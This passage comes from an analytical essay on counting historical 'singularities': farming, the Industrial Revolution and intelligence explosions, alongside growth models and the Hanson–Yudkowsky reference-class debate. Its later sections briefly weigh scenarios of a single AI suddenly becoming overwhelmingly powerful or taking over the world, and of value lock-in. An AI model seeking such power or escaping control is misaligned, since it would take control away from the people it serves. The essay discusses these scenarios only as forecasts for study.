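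However, the method probably understates the growth of farming societies. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* points out that it normally gives every occupied site the same weight, but farming villages were probably larger than foragers' camps. If villages held four times as many people as camps and replaced them over 4,000 years, correcting for this would add about 0.035 percentage points to yearly growth, nearly doubling the European rate. The finding that farmers and foragers grew equally fast is much less secure than the small error margins make it appear.

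The size of the area studied also matters. Silva and Vander Linden (2017) collected 14,535 radiocarbon dates from Europe and the Near East for *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*. They first analysed all the dates together, then divided them into 11 regions according to when farming arrived.

| Area | Population when farming arrived |
|---|---|
| Europe and the Near East together | no lasting change from growth of about 0.04 percent a year |
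| Levant and Anatolia | steady growth after a long period with almost none |
| Balkans, Adriatic, Central Europe, Britain and Ireland | sudden booms |
| Western Mediterranean, Northern Europe, Southern Scandinavia | no clear change linked to farming |
| Aegean and Atlantic coast | too few dates to be sure |

The booms came at different times, so they largely disappear in the combined total for all regions. Migration also caused some of them. Ancient DNA from the Balkans and Central Europe shows that the farmers were newcomers who mixed little with local foragers. A boom in one region also often came just after a drop in the region that farmers had reached earlier. Such a boom can transform a region without making the whole population grow faster.

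In the 2020 discussion, Christiano questioned whether the regional surges were separate events. He argued that one can fit two exponential curves to almost any of these records, but the curves differ from region to region, and so do the events that supposedly caused the change. Random growth around a smooth acceleration would produce similar records. He also distrusted radiocarbon counts for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made, because such changes affect how much datable material they leave behind.

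Garfinkel answered that the studies usually attribute each surge to the start of intensive farming in the region. But he conceded that researchers might be dating intensive farming by the surge itself, in which case the link would be true by definition. He estimated about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence could not help distinguish jumps from smooth acceleration.

### When sustained growth began in England

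The records for industry are much better, but historians disagree in a similar way. They once described a sharp take-off in the late eighteenth century, when the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the factory transformed the British economy. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published output estimates consistent with this view. Charles Feinstein later used their figures to calculate productivity growth of 0.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and 1.3 percent from 1801 to 1830, according to *Factor Prices*, a paper on British industrial growth. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered these rates to 0.1 and 0.35 percent.

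Much of the argument was about how to average growth across very different industries. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by 2,200 percent and iron by 350 percent, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. An older index in effect gave cotton and iron weights of 12 percent each, when their actual shares of industrial output were nearer 6 percent. If every other industry had doubled its output, total industrial output would have risen 4.8-fold using the 12 percent weights, but only 3.4-fold using 6 percent. The spectacular inventions affected only a small part of the economy at first. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, an essay on the debate, sums up the new consensus: "There was an Industrial Revolution, and it was slow."

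Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, went back much further, to 1250. They used wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period. Land was scarce, so wages tended to fall when population rose. In their simplest model,

log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.70 × log population

The figure of 0.70 comes from comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, before and after the Black Death. If the population halves and productivity stays the same, the equation gives a wage increase of 62 percent. A larger increase would mean that productivity had risen too. By 1630, after three centuries of plague and recovery, English wages and population were almost exactly the same as in 1300, so productivity could hardly have changed. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above what they had been in earlier periods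 with the same population.

From these movements, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 percent per decade until 1800 and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors, however, found slow growth in British output per person from 1270 onward. Philippon's additive model has its first break in 1650.

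| Estimate | Earlier productivity growth, percent a year | Later growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, from Deane and Cole | 0.2 (1760–1800) | 1.3 (1801–1830) | 6.5-fold |
| Crafts and Harley | 0.1 (1760–1800) | 0.35 (1800–1830) | 3.5-fold |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, main model | 0.2 (1600–1800) | 0.5 (1810–1860) | 2.5-fold |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, simplest model | 0.4 (1600–1810) | 1.8 (after 1810) | 4.5-fold |

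Crafts and Harley made the Industrial Revolution look smaller, but they also lowered the earlier growth rate, so their figures still show a sizeable jump. With a threefold threshold, the early nineteenth century counts as a turning point in every row except the one for the main model of Bouscasse and colleagues.

The two models used by Bouscasse and colleagues differ mainly in how they treat land. Before steam power, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal removed that limit. The main model treats this as a change in the structure of the economy and attributes only the remaining growth to productivity. The simplest model attributes all of it to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues say the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. Someone who counts singularities by productivity could therefore include or exclude the Industrial Revolution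 without disputing any facts about it.

They also decided in advance that there would be two breaks, so the model could not have found three. They fixed one at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution and used the data to estimate the date of the other, between 1550 and 1800. That earlier date is also fairly uncertain, since the simplest version of the model leaves a 27 percent chance that the break came after 1680.

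A threshold based on ratios is also hard to apply here, because if growth was zero before 1600, any later growth is an infinite increase and passes every threshold. Kremer's population figures imply growth of about 0.4 percent per decade before 1600, which is within the model's margin of error. At that rate, the increase in 1600 is fivefold, twice as large as the one in 1810, so a threshold of three would make 1600 England's only singularity.

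Energy use gives a different date again. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce estimates for England and Wales by the historian E. A. Wrigley, in which the doubling time falls from about 100 years in 1560 to 1700, to 62 years in the eighteenth century and 27 years in 1800 to 1850. When Wrigley's figure for 1750 is included, the doubling time drops sharply in the middle of the eighteenth century, from 111 years before 1750 to 43 years after it, about where the older historians had put the change. Without that figure, the acceleration looks steady.

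### DeLong's two stages

DeLong, whose estimates of world product Hanson used, divides the industrial period differently. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (DeLong, 2013), he has one stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities of modern life, and another from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. He argues that the economy has driven events since 1750, whereas before then it changed so slowly that it was only the background to history.

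DeLong gives no growth rates for the two stages, but other estimates show that only the second would pass a threshold for living standards. English wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 because the population grew fast. Crafts and Harley's figures imply that British income per head rose by about 0.5 percent a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate, income in the world's leading industrial country did not double during DeLong's first stage. In Maddison's figures, world income per head rose roughly ninefold between 1870 and 2010.

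Even the second stage does not meet the threshold if it requires most people to be rich. DeLong called the new world "only half-made". By his count, only 10 percent of people in 2013 lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000 a year, and at least a quarter still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had.

### Shalizi's singularity in the past

DeLong was endorsing an argument by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010), Shalizi wrote that the Singularity had already happened, that people call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but supported it by listing six features people expect of a singularity and finding all six in the industrial era.

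The first is exponential but unpredictable growth in technology, which makes long-term forecasts impossible even for geniuses. In 1798, for example, the economist Thomas Malthus explained how population growth kept wages down. His account described earlier centuries fairly well but predicted the next one poorly. The word "exponential" adds little, because growth of 0.5 percent a year is also exponential.

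The second item, a disorienting change in ecology, mentality and social organisation, fits industry well and farming at least as well. Writing also changed how people thought and governed. The third item, the end of old limits on space and time, fits the railway and the telegraph, but writing had already let people send words to distant places and later generations.

Shalizi's case is weakest on the fourth item, the embrace of a fusion between humans and machines. Factory workers spent their days tending machines, but few people in 1918 had joined their bodies or minds to one in the way that writers about the future imagine.

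Shalizi's fifth item is the creation of vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people, by which he means markets and bureaucracies. Modern ones are much larger, but ancient empires also ran on written records, taxes and officials. The last item is the drive of such systems to expand. Ancient empires expanded too. Farming also meets this test if we apply it to a way of life, since it spread across Europe in a series of pulses over several thousand years.

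| Item on the checklist | Industry | Farming | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, unpredictable growth in technology | yes | no | no |
| Disorienting change in human life | yes | yes | yes |
| End of old limits on space and time | yes | no | yes |
| Fusion of humans and machines | doubtful | no | no |
| Vast systems of information and control | yes | no | yes |
| Drive to expand | yes | yes | yes |

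Some of these judgements are open to dispute, but on this reading only industry qualifies at a threshold of five items. Writing also qualifies at four, and farming at two. Shalizi does not say how many items an event needs.

The checklist also omits what Vinge considered essential, the arrival of minds greater than human. Markets and bureaucracies process more information than any person can, but Shalizi writes that they "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The list omits speed too. Vinge's slower scenario takes years, while the long nineteenth century lasted more than a hundred. So Shalizi has a good case that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity in the broad sense of a break with earlier trends, but he has not shown that Vinge's event has happened. Like Vinge, he writes of a single event, "the Singularity", but he places it in the past.

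The date of 1918 is hard to defend. Shalizi gives no argument for it, and DeLong's second stage runs for almost another century. (In a later introduction to his essay, DeLong dates "the real singularity" from 1776 to 1914, which would leave out most of that stage.) The economist J. W. Mason agreed with Shalizi in *The Singularity Is Over*, adding that "by any reasonable metric" innovation had been slower in the past half-century than in any other since the late eighteenth century. That is not true of productivity. US productivity growth had slowed to 1.25 percent a year by the late 1980s, but this was still more than twice the rate that Bouscasse and colleagues give for England between 1810 and 1860. A reader of Mason's post also objected that China and many other countries were still industrialising.

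### One transition, two events or many

Farming began separately at least 11 times. Industry had one main beginning, in Britain, and other countries copied it at different times. Counting beginnings therefore gives at least 12 events, but counting each arrival of farming or industry in a new place gives many more, including some arrivals of industry that are still under way.

If we count only changes that eventually reached most of humanity, there are two events, as in Hanson's CES version without animal brains. A historian who works in steps of 20,000 years would see these two as a single transition from foraging to industry, because everything from the first crops to the steam engine fits into the last 6 percent of our species' history.

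The economic historian Jack Goldstone has also described earlier periods of prosperity that faded, in places such as ancient Rome, Song China and the Islamic world. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity growth of 3 percent per decade would eventually double wages, and wages would take centuries to fall back after that growth stopped. A regional count of turning points with a low threshold would include such periods, unless it also required the change to last.

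Switching between ways of counting can produce almost any total. Someone who merges 11 beginnings of farming, spread over 8,000 years, into one event cannot consistently count the changes in English growth in 1600 and 1810 as two. This is true even after allowing for the slower pace of prehistory, because early populations doubled several times in those 8,000 years, while the 210 years between the English changes is much less than one doubling time of Hanson's farming economy.

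## Theories of why such a change would repeat or happen only once

Historians can count farming and industry as two events or as dozens, and neither growth records nor lists of milestones settle the number. A theory of what causes such changes might help. The changes should repeat if their cause builds up again after each one, and stop if the cause can operate only once or if one change prevents later ones.

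### Growth modes that need a large economy

Any theory of growth modes has to explain why the fast ones came so late. The economy took more than 200,000 years to double in the hunting era, but later proved capable of doubling every 15 years. One of Hanson's two answers was that each mode needs an economy of a minimum size. A cotton mill, for instance, would have been useless to a band of foragers who had nobody to sell thousands of shirts to.

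Each growth mode enlarges the economy, bringing it closer to the minimum size the next mode requires. A graph of growth rate against world product would therefore look like a staircase, and Hanson's data have roughly that shape. But the theory does not guarantee another step. Hanson acknowledged that the economy may already be growing at close to the fastest rate possible at any size.

If scale means the size of the whole world economy, the theory explains farming poorly, because the number of people in China could not have affected whether maize was worth planting in Mexico. A minimum population density in each region fits better, since farming was worthwhile mainly where people had depleted the wild food. But each region would then reach its own minimum at its own time, so the theory supports counting farming as at least 11 changes instead of one.

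Hanson's other answer was that people in a larger economy make more attempts at finding a new mode, and his figures allow a rough check. Before industry, most people lived near subsistence, so the number of attempts should be proportional to the total years people lived. For an exponentially growing population, this total is the final population times the doubling time, divided by 0.69. The hunting era ended with about 4 million people and had a doubling time of 224,000 years, which gives 1.3 trillion person-years. The farming era ended with about 720 million and had a doubling time of 909 years, which gives 0.9 trillion.

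The two totals are surprisingly close, although the first depends on guesses about prehistoric populations. They imply different things for the next mode depending on whether the number of attempts scales with population or output. People have lived roughly 0.7 trillion years since 1750, so a new mode is not overdue if population is the right measure. For output, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts world product at $74 trillion in 2019 and a year's subsistence at $400, so the world was producing enough to keep 185 billion people at subsistence. Measured this way, the total since 1750 is well over five trillion years of life at subsistence. If a new mode takes one trillion such years on average to find, the chance of going five trillion without finding one is less than 1 percent.

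### Cities that must keep innovating

The model of a growing city mentioned in the first section offers another reason for repetition. It comes from Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, whose team included the physicist Geoffrey West. They compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities follow the formula

Y = Y₀ × N^β

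where N is the city's population and Y₀ is a constant. For patents in American cities, β is 1.27, so a city with twice the population has 2.4 times the patents, or about 21 percent more per person. For road surface in German cities, β is 0.83, so the larger city needs 11 percent less road per person. People in larger cities even walk faster.

To turn this into a theory of growth, they assumed that a city spends its resources Y in two ways. It uses R a year to maintain each resident and E to add each new one. The population therefore grows by

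yearly increase in N = (Y₀ × N^β − R × N) / E

If β is less than 1, maintenance eventually takes up all the city's resources and the city stops growing. If β equals 1, growth is exponential. If β is greater than 1, a large enough city has a surplus per person that rises with its size, so its growth accelerates until its population becomes infinite at a finite date.

No city has the resources to grow without limit. When resources run short, the city stagnates and then collapses, unless an innovation changes the constants and starts a new growth curve. Each new curve starts from a larger population, N, and reaches infinity in a time roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so each innovation has to come sooner than the last. Bettencourt and colleagues roughly estimate that a city of one million has about 50 years to innovate. With β at 1.1, the times for larger populations are as follows.

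| Population at the start of a cycle | Latest date for the next innovation |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 years later |
| 10 million | 40 years later |
| 100 million | 32 years later |
| 1 billion | 25 years later |

These four cycles take the population from one million to 10 billion, more people than are alive today, in less than 150 years. Innovation keeps each curve from reaching infinity, but if the cycles could continue, infinitely many of them would fit into about 243 years.

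This theory describes many small resets, none of which would pass a threshold based on growth rates, such as Hanson's. If only the population changes from one cycle to the next, a city ten times larger runs through its cycle just 26 percent faster. The population would have to be 59,000 times larger for the cycle to run three times as fast.

The evidence for the cycles comes mainly from New York, where the population grew in accelerating bursts, each shorter than the last, with brief slowdowns in between. But the values of β come from comparing different cities in the same year, and a city that doubles in size won't necessarily come to resemble one that was already twice as large. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) makes this objection.

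Whether the population becomes infinite also depends on the exact formula. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn, 2013) tests a logarithmic rule that often fits the data about as well. Under that rule, growth still accelerates, but the population never becomes infinite, so there is no fixed deadline for the next innovation. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn prefer the original formula because the logarithmic one implies odd things about small places, such as that American towns with fewer than about 200 people would file no patents and Brazilian ones with fewer than 14,454 would have no murders. But they concede that the two curves are very hard to tell apart except near the point where the population becomes infinite, which no real city reaches, and that actual cities grow in more complicated ways than either formula describes.

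### Ranks of thought

A third reason for repetition comes from how people think. *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (Benzon, 2017) summarises a theory Benzon developed with David Hays, in which human culture has passed through four ranks of cognition. Each rank has its own medium and allows a new kind of thinking.

| Rank | Medium | New kind of thinking | Emerged (years before 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
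| 1 | speech | abstraction, through metaphor | 50,000 |
| 2 | writing | rationalization, through definitions | 5,000 |
| 3 | calculation | theory, through algorithms | 500 |
| 4 | computing | models and control | 50 |

People reach a new rank of thought by examining the tools of the old one. In Benzon and Hays's words, "The new thinker can think about what the old thinker thought with." Aristotle, for example, examined the concepts of an earlier age. People who have not taken such a step cannot imagine the world beyond it, which is why Benzon calls each step a singularity in von Neumann's sense. The process can repeat because any system of thought can become the subject of the next one.

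The list has four entries and includes neither farming nor industry. Each rank lasted about a tenth as long as the one before, so a fifth rank should have emerged around 2012. Benzon did not claim to have found it, and he doubted that the gaps could keep shrinking tenfold, because people have to think up a new system and need time to outgrow the one they were raised in. If that takes at least 25 years, there could be many more ranks, but no more than four per century.

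The shrinking gaps are weak evidence. Dates of 50,000, 5,000, 500 and 50 years ago converge on the present, whenever that is, for the same reason that Kurzweil's chart does. The dates also depend on which event marks each rank. Benzon writes that the fourth kind of thinking perhaps began with Darwin. If it began in 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, the tenfold pattern would put the fifth rank in the 1890s.

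### The last invention

Benzon's limit on the pace of new ranks assumes that humans do the thinking. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts without that assumption. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine that can design better machines is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Even if I. J. Good is right that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, there could be more than one singularity. The machine and its successors would go on inventing, and some of their inventions might change the world as much as the machine itself did. People often take Good's claim as a reason to expect only one singularity, but it implies only that later inventions wouldn't need human inventors. The series might even become longer, since better inventors should find more things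 to invent.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a stronger argument for treating machine intelligence as unique. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in more of the same, but have never been able to use them to build larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. All known technology is therefore the work of a brain whose design has hardly changed. A machine that could improve its own hardware and software would not have this limit, so it should grow much faster than anything in the economic record.

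Yudkowsky illustrates the feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to, on average. It died down when that number was below one and doubled every two minutes when it was 1.0006. Yudkowsky compares this number to how much further improvement each improvement in intelligence makes possible. Small differences around one would determine whether the process fades or explodes, so the earlier growth of the economy may be a poor guide.

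In Yudkowsky's simplest numerical example, engineers take 18 months to double the speed of computers, and the engineers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe this result, because physical limits would prevent it and chips may become harder to design. He thinks only that faster engineers should produce faster progress.

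One objection is that improving minds may become harder too quickly. Suppose the return on mental work is its base-10 logarithm. Then 1,000 units of work give an improvement of 3, and adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the return only to 3.0013. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle". Two cases bear on whether it would happen, though neither is very close to a machine redesigning itself. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, which is some evidence for a fizzle. But Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

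Another objection, which Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, is that any one machine would be small compared with a world economy of billions of people. Most improvements in machines would still come from the rest of the economy. Growth would then rise gradually as machines took over more of the work, and the result would be another growth mode. (The two men also disagree about which past events are fair comparisons.)

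In Yudkowsky's argument, too, machine intelligence would repeat an earlier kind of change. He imagines a graph of how much complex order appears on Earth per unit of time, with sudden jumps when natural selection began and when human intelligence arrived, and machine intelligence would be the third. To compare the first two, he calculates that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and notes that a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. The argument gives a good reason to leave out farming and industry, but it replaces them with two much older events.

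The change could also happen again after that, because every machine that designs a better designer changes what does the improving. If these steps follow one another closely, it is natural to call them one intelligence explosion. Forethought's 2025 distinction between explosions in software, chip technology and chip production shows how they might instead happen years apart. Suppose that better software speeds up progress a hundredfold for a year and then runs out of easy gains, and that new chip factories set off a second burst after another ten years. Someone who sets the threshold at a tenfold speedup would count two singularities. If the factories were ready within a month, the same two causes would look like a single event.

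### A lasting lock-in

An advanced civilization might also prevent further turning points by making itself permanent. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay series *The Most Important Century* raises the possibility that technology developed this century could let whoever directs the settlement of space choose the settlements' rulers and values. Those arrangements might then last for billions of years.

His main mechanism depends on digital people, who are detailed computer simulations of human minds. The designers could put them in a virtual environment that resets whenever society changes in a forbidden way, for instance if a particular religion gains or loses dominance. Earlier governments could not return a whole society to a previous state, and when rulers died, their successors had other ideas.

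Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weak points of his argument and says he could have explained more fully how AI would cause it. He also notes that a species from outside the galaxy could still disrupt a locked-in civilization.

Lock-in of values also need not end growth. A government with permanent values might want as much wealth as possible, and its economy could pass through several more growth modes while its laws and religion stayed the same. Someone who counts turning points by world product would record each new mode, but someone who counts changes in how people live and govern themselves might record none.

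If a singularity is a change that nobody can foresee, the designers also couldn't block it specifically, because they would have to think of it beforehand. They could instead reset the environment after any large change, but that would also undo most economic growth. A lock-in that reliably ends every kind of singularity would therefore probably have to be stagnant.

### Many changes before a single date

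Theories that the change repeats and theories that it happens only once can describe the same future, because a series of ever faster growth modes can reach infinity by a fixed date, as Hall objected. The table shows how this happens if the first mode has a doubling time of 15 years, every mode lasts ten doublings, and each new mode grows a hundred times as fast as the last.

| Mode | Doubling time | Length of the mode | Years since the start |
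|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 150 years | 150 |
| 2 | 55 days | 1.5 years | 151.5 |
| 3 | 13 hours | about 5 days | 151.515 |
| 4 | 8 minutes | 79 minutes | 151.51515 |

However many modes there are, their lengths add up to less than 152 years, so what Roodman calls "a cascade of revolutions" would end at a single date.

The sequence of modes would still end at a finite date if the jumps were smaller. If each mode were only twice as fast as the one before, the modes would last 150, 75, 37.5 years and so on, for a total of 300 years. There would be no such date if the speedups shrank quickly enough to keep the doubling time above some minimum.

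A spinning coin similarly wobbles faster and faster as it settles on a table, and in an idealised description it makes infinitely many turns before it stops at a definite moment. Johansen and Sornette use this example in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* to explain why a real system can follow such a formula closely without ever becoming infinite. In a real coin, friction takes over and smooths the final moments. They interpret the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 in the same way, as a sign that humanity is approaching a change of regime around the middle of this century.

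The count depends on how finely an observer divides time. In the example above, a person born in year 120 would live through the end of the first mode and all of the others. They would probably remember one enormous upheaval around the age of thirty. A historian with a minute-by-minute record could list the modes separately. If a mode had to last at least a generation to count, only the first would qualify, and both observers would count one great change.

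### How many more modes could there be?

In practice, physical limits would keep the number of modes finite. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that 8,200 years of 2 percent annual growth would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

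The calculation is correct. At 2 percent a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years, so in 8,200 years it doubles 234 times and grows by a factor of about 3 × 10^70. If each mode lasts ten doublings, at most 23 more can fit in that period. If each lasts 7.6 doublings, as Hanson's farming mode did, at most 30 can.

Faster growth uses up the same number of doublings sooner. Karnofsky calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20. Even these limits are generous, because in 20 years nobody could get beyond 20 light-years from Earth, and the region within that distance is a tiny part of the galaxy. But restricting the economy to the mass of the Sun removes only about 42 doublings.

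Energy sets a tighter limit. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or about tenfold per century. At that rate, energy use would equal the Sun's entire output in 1,400 years and the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy in 2,500.

| Limit | Doublings from today | Further modes of ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One of today's economies per atom in the galaxy | 232 | 23 |
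| One of today's economies per atom of the Sun's mass | 190 | 19 |
| The energy output of every star in the galaxy | 83 | 8 |
| The energy output of the Sun | 46 | 4 |

The last two rows apply only if energy use grows in proportion to output. An economy that doubled its energy efficiency with every few doublings of output could grow further.

An economy's growth rate is limited as well as its size. If every mode is a hundred times faster than the last, the sixth mode in the earlier example has a doubling time of about a twentieth of a second. Light takes nearly that long to cross the Earth. An economy spread over the planet could hardly double before news from one side reached the other, so the number of hundredfold speedups still to come is probably closer to five than to 23.

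Hanson expected an early end too. Even if the economy took as long as two years to double in the next mode, and the mode lasted twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years. He was unsure how many faster modes might follow, but thought growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

Some readers objected that people could keep raising the quality of life through creativity, without using more material. Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already granted that a civilization might somehow get the value of today's whole economy out of a single atom, but he thought this would require a transformation far beyond anything in human history. If so, escaping the material limit on growth would itself be a singularity.

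### What an infinity in a formula means

Physicists have long dealt with formulas that predict infinities. *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (Hut, 2017) gives the example of early models of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. The physics of the time predicted that an electron would lose energy and fall into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the attraction would become infinitely strong. Physicists took this as a sign that the model was wrong at that scale, and over the next few decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

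The astrophysicist Hut concludes that a predicted technological singularity is likewise only a sign that new regularities will take over. But his example is the exponential growth of computing power, which never reaches infinity and so is no such sign. His point applies better to von Foerster's population formula, the urban growth equation and a chain of ever faster modes.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman identifies delay as one thing his growth model leaves out. He gives the example of an economy that reinvests its output once per generation. Output rises from 1 to 4 to 36, and would next reach 1,764. The growth rate keeps rising, but output is finite after any number of generations because each round of invention and investment takes time. Output in his model becomes infinite only because the model treats innovation as continuous and the spread of new ideas as instant.

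The simpler formula also leaves out the supply of natural resources. When Roodman added resources that a growing economy uses up faster than sunlight renews them, the explosion in output turned into a collapse. He does not treat this as a forecast, since people may change their behaviour or find substitutes. But it shows that the same feedback between output and invention can lead to a boom or a crash, depending on the supply of resources.

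A growth formula that goes to infinity does not show what will happen once the formula stops holding. In Bettencourt and colleagues' model, a city may innovate and start a new cycle of growth, or it may collapse. Physical limits imply that growth in world product must eventually slow. If growth stopped within a few years after centuries of expansion, people's expectations would be as badly wrong as if it had sped up.

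## Which past events to compare with, and what the count does to a forecast

Nobody has a theory good enough to predict when the next great change will come. A forecaster can instead ignore causes, collect similar past cases, called a reference class, and assume that the new case will turn out much as they did. A forecast made this way is called an outside view, while one that works through the details of the new case is called an inside view.

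For ordinary plans, the outside view often gives the more accurate forecast. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. They would have forecast better by ignoring their plans and repeating that answer.

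A list of past singularities could also help forecast the next one. The number of events and the period they cover give a rate, and the events themselves suggest how large and how fast the next one might be. But the forecaster must first decide which events belong on the list.

### Three classes and three forecasts

In June 2008 Hanson used his growth modes as a reference class in a blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*. The class had "perhaps four" members: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he concluded that another singularity was perhaps overdue and that the switch would take a few years at most.

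Hanson also noted that the groups that started each new growth mode seemed to gain less of an advantage each time. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, for example, but did not gain much relative to the rest of western Europe. He thought this was partly because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on each other. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next singularity, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". One reader objected that farms and factories are easy to copy, but the owner of an AI can keep its code hidden on a server.

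Yudkowsky debated Hanson on their shared blog later that year, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's list was wrong because farming "sets too low a standard". He wrote in 2010 that if he had to choose a class, it would be huge changes in how the world produces things that work well. That class has two earlier members, the origin of life and the time when humans began designing things that evolution had not. By this comparison, anyone who expects the future to continue much as before will look far too cautious. The class also suggests a very unequal outcome, since all known life descends from the first molecule that copied itself, and the molecules around it left no descendants.

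A third writer, who posted on LessWrong as taw, classed belief in a singularity with other beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil. He dismissed the singularity because, he said, such beliefs had a success rate of zero.

| Reference class | Past members | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in the growth rate (Hanson) | perhaps four | a much faster economy, perhaps overdue, with moderate inequality |
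| Changes in what does the designing (Yudkowsky) | two | a break far larger than farming, possibly from a single place |
| Predictions of a new world (taw) | many, all said to have failed | nothing unusual |

The forecasts differ partly because the three writers drew different information from their reference classes. Yudkowsky used his only to judge how large the event would be. Treated as a rate, two events in nearly four billion years would give a chance of about one in 20 million per century, which is far from what he believed.

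The third class contains predictions instead of events, so it measures how well people predict. If nobody foresaw farming or industry, its record would show no successes, even though both transformed the world.

### Should causal reasoning replace the comparison?

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep responding with its own class. He thought people facing such a question look for a class that supports what they already believe, then present the result as neutral statistics. When Hanson suggested past contacts as the obvious guide to meeting aliens, Yudkowsky replied that one could just as well extend the trend toward more peaceful contacts and expect extremely peaceful aliens.

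He also argued that the experiments on planning do not support Hanson's use of the method. A student's next essay follows many similar ones. It differs from them no more than they differ from each other, and much the same forces produce them all. Hanson had only four events, and Yudkowsky thought the differences involved were too large for that kind of inference.

Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes. We can predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because it has killed other people, or because we know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second kind of prediction could work even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. Yudkowsky thought that for something as new as a self-improving machine, causal reasoning could support only loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up, and not a doubling time.

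Hanson answered that causal reasoning also requires choosing categories. Every description keeps some features of a thing and drops others, and the right ones to keep depend on the question. We consider a hammer's weight and size when judging whether it is easy to carry, but its length and conductivity when judging whether it is dangerous in a thunderstorm. "Intelligence" and "self-improvement" are simplified descriptions too. Hanson preferred the concepts economists use to study growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, to concepts Yudkowsky had largely worked out himself.

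Yudkowsky replied that using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion.

Hanson is right that Yudkowsky also had to choose categories, and Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which his method had competed with simple extrapolation. But the economists' record supports Hanson less than it seems to, because they have tested their ideas mainly on industrial-era economies, and success there does not show that animal brains and factories belong on the same list. Yudkowsky's argument about the barrel therefore still holds, although it does not show that causal reasoning would predict any better.

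Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky had treated one blog post as his whole case, although Hanson had written much more about the subject. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to end discussion, but he objected, rightly, that the post's warning to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception made any causal argument look suspect before anyone had heard it.

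The disagreement led to different forecasts. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance above 10 percent.

Stuart Armstrong's *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017) suggests judging such a class by whether its members are likely to share a cause. Armstrong doubted that Hanson's do. He asked whether finding a new collection of documents from the Industrial Revolution would change our view of how farming began. A commenter said that a large enough collection might. The recent transitions could all have come from changes in how innovations spread, with printing as the change that led to industry. If so, Hanson's class is reasonable, but the reason for trusting it is a causal theory, which Hanson had hoped to do without.

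### Two transitions or twelve

Suppose the reference class is farming and industry. Two transitions in 12,000 years is one every 60 centuries, which gives a chance of about 1.7 percent for the next century if the rate is constant. If we count each independent beginning of farming separately, plus industry, there are twelve transitions and the chance is about 10 percent.

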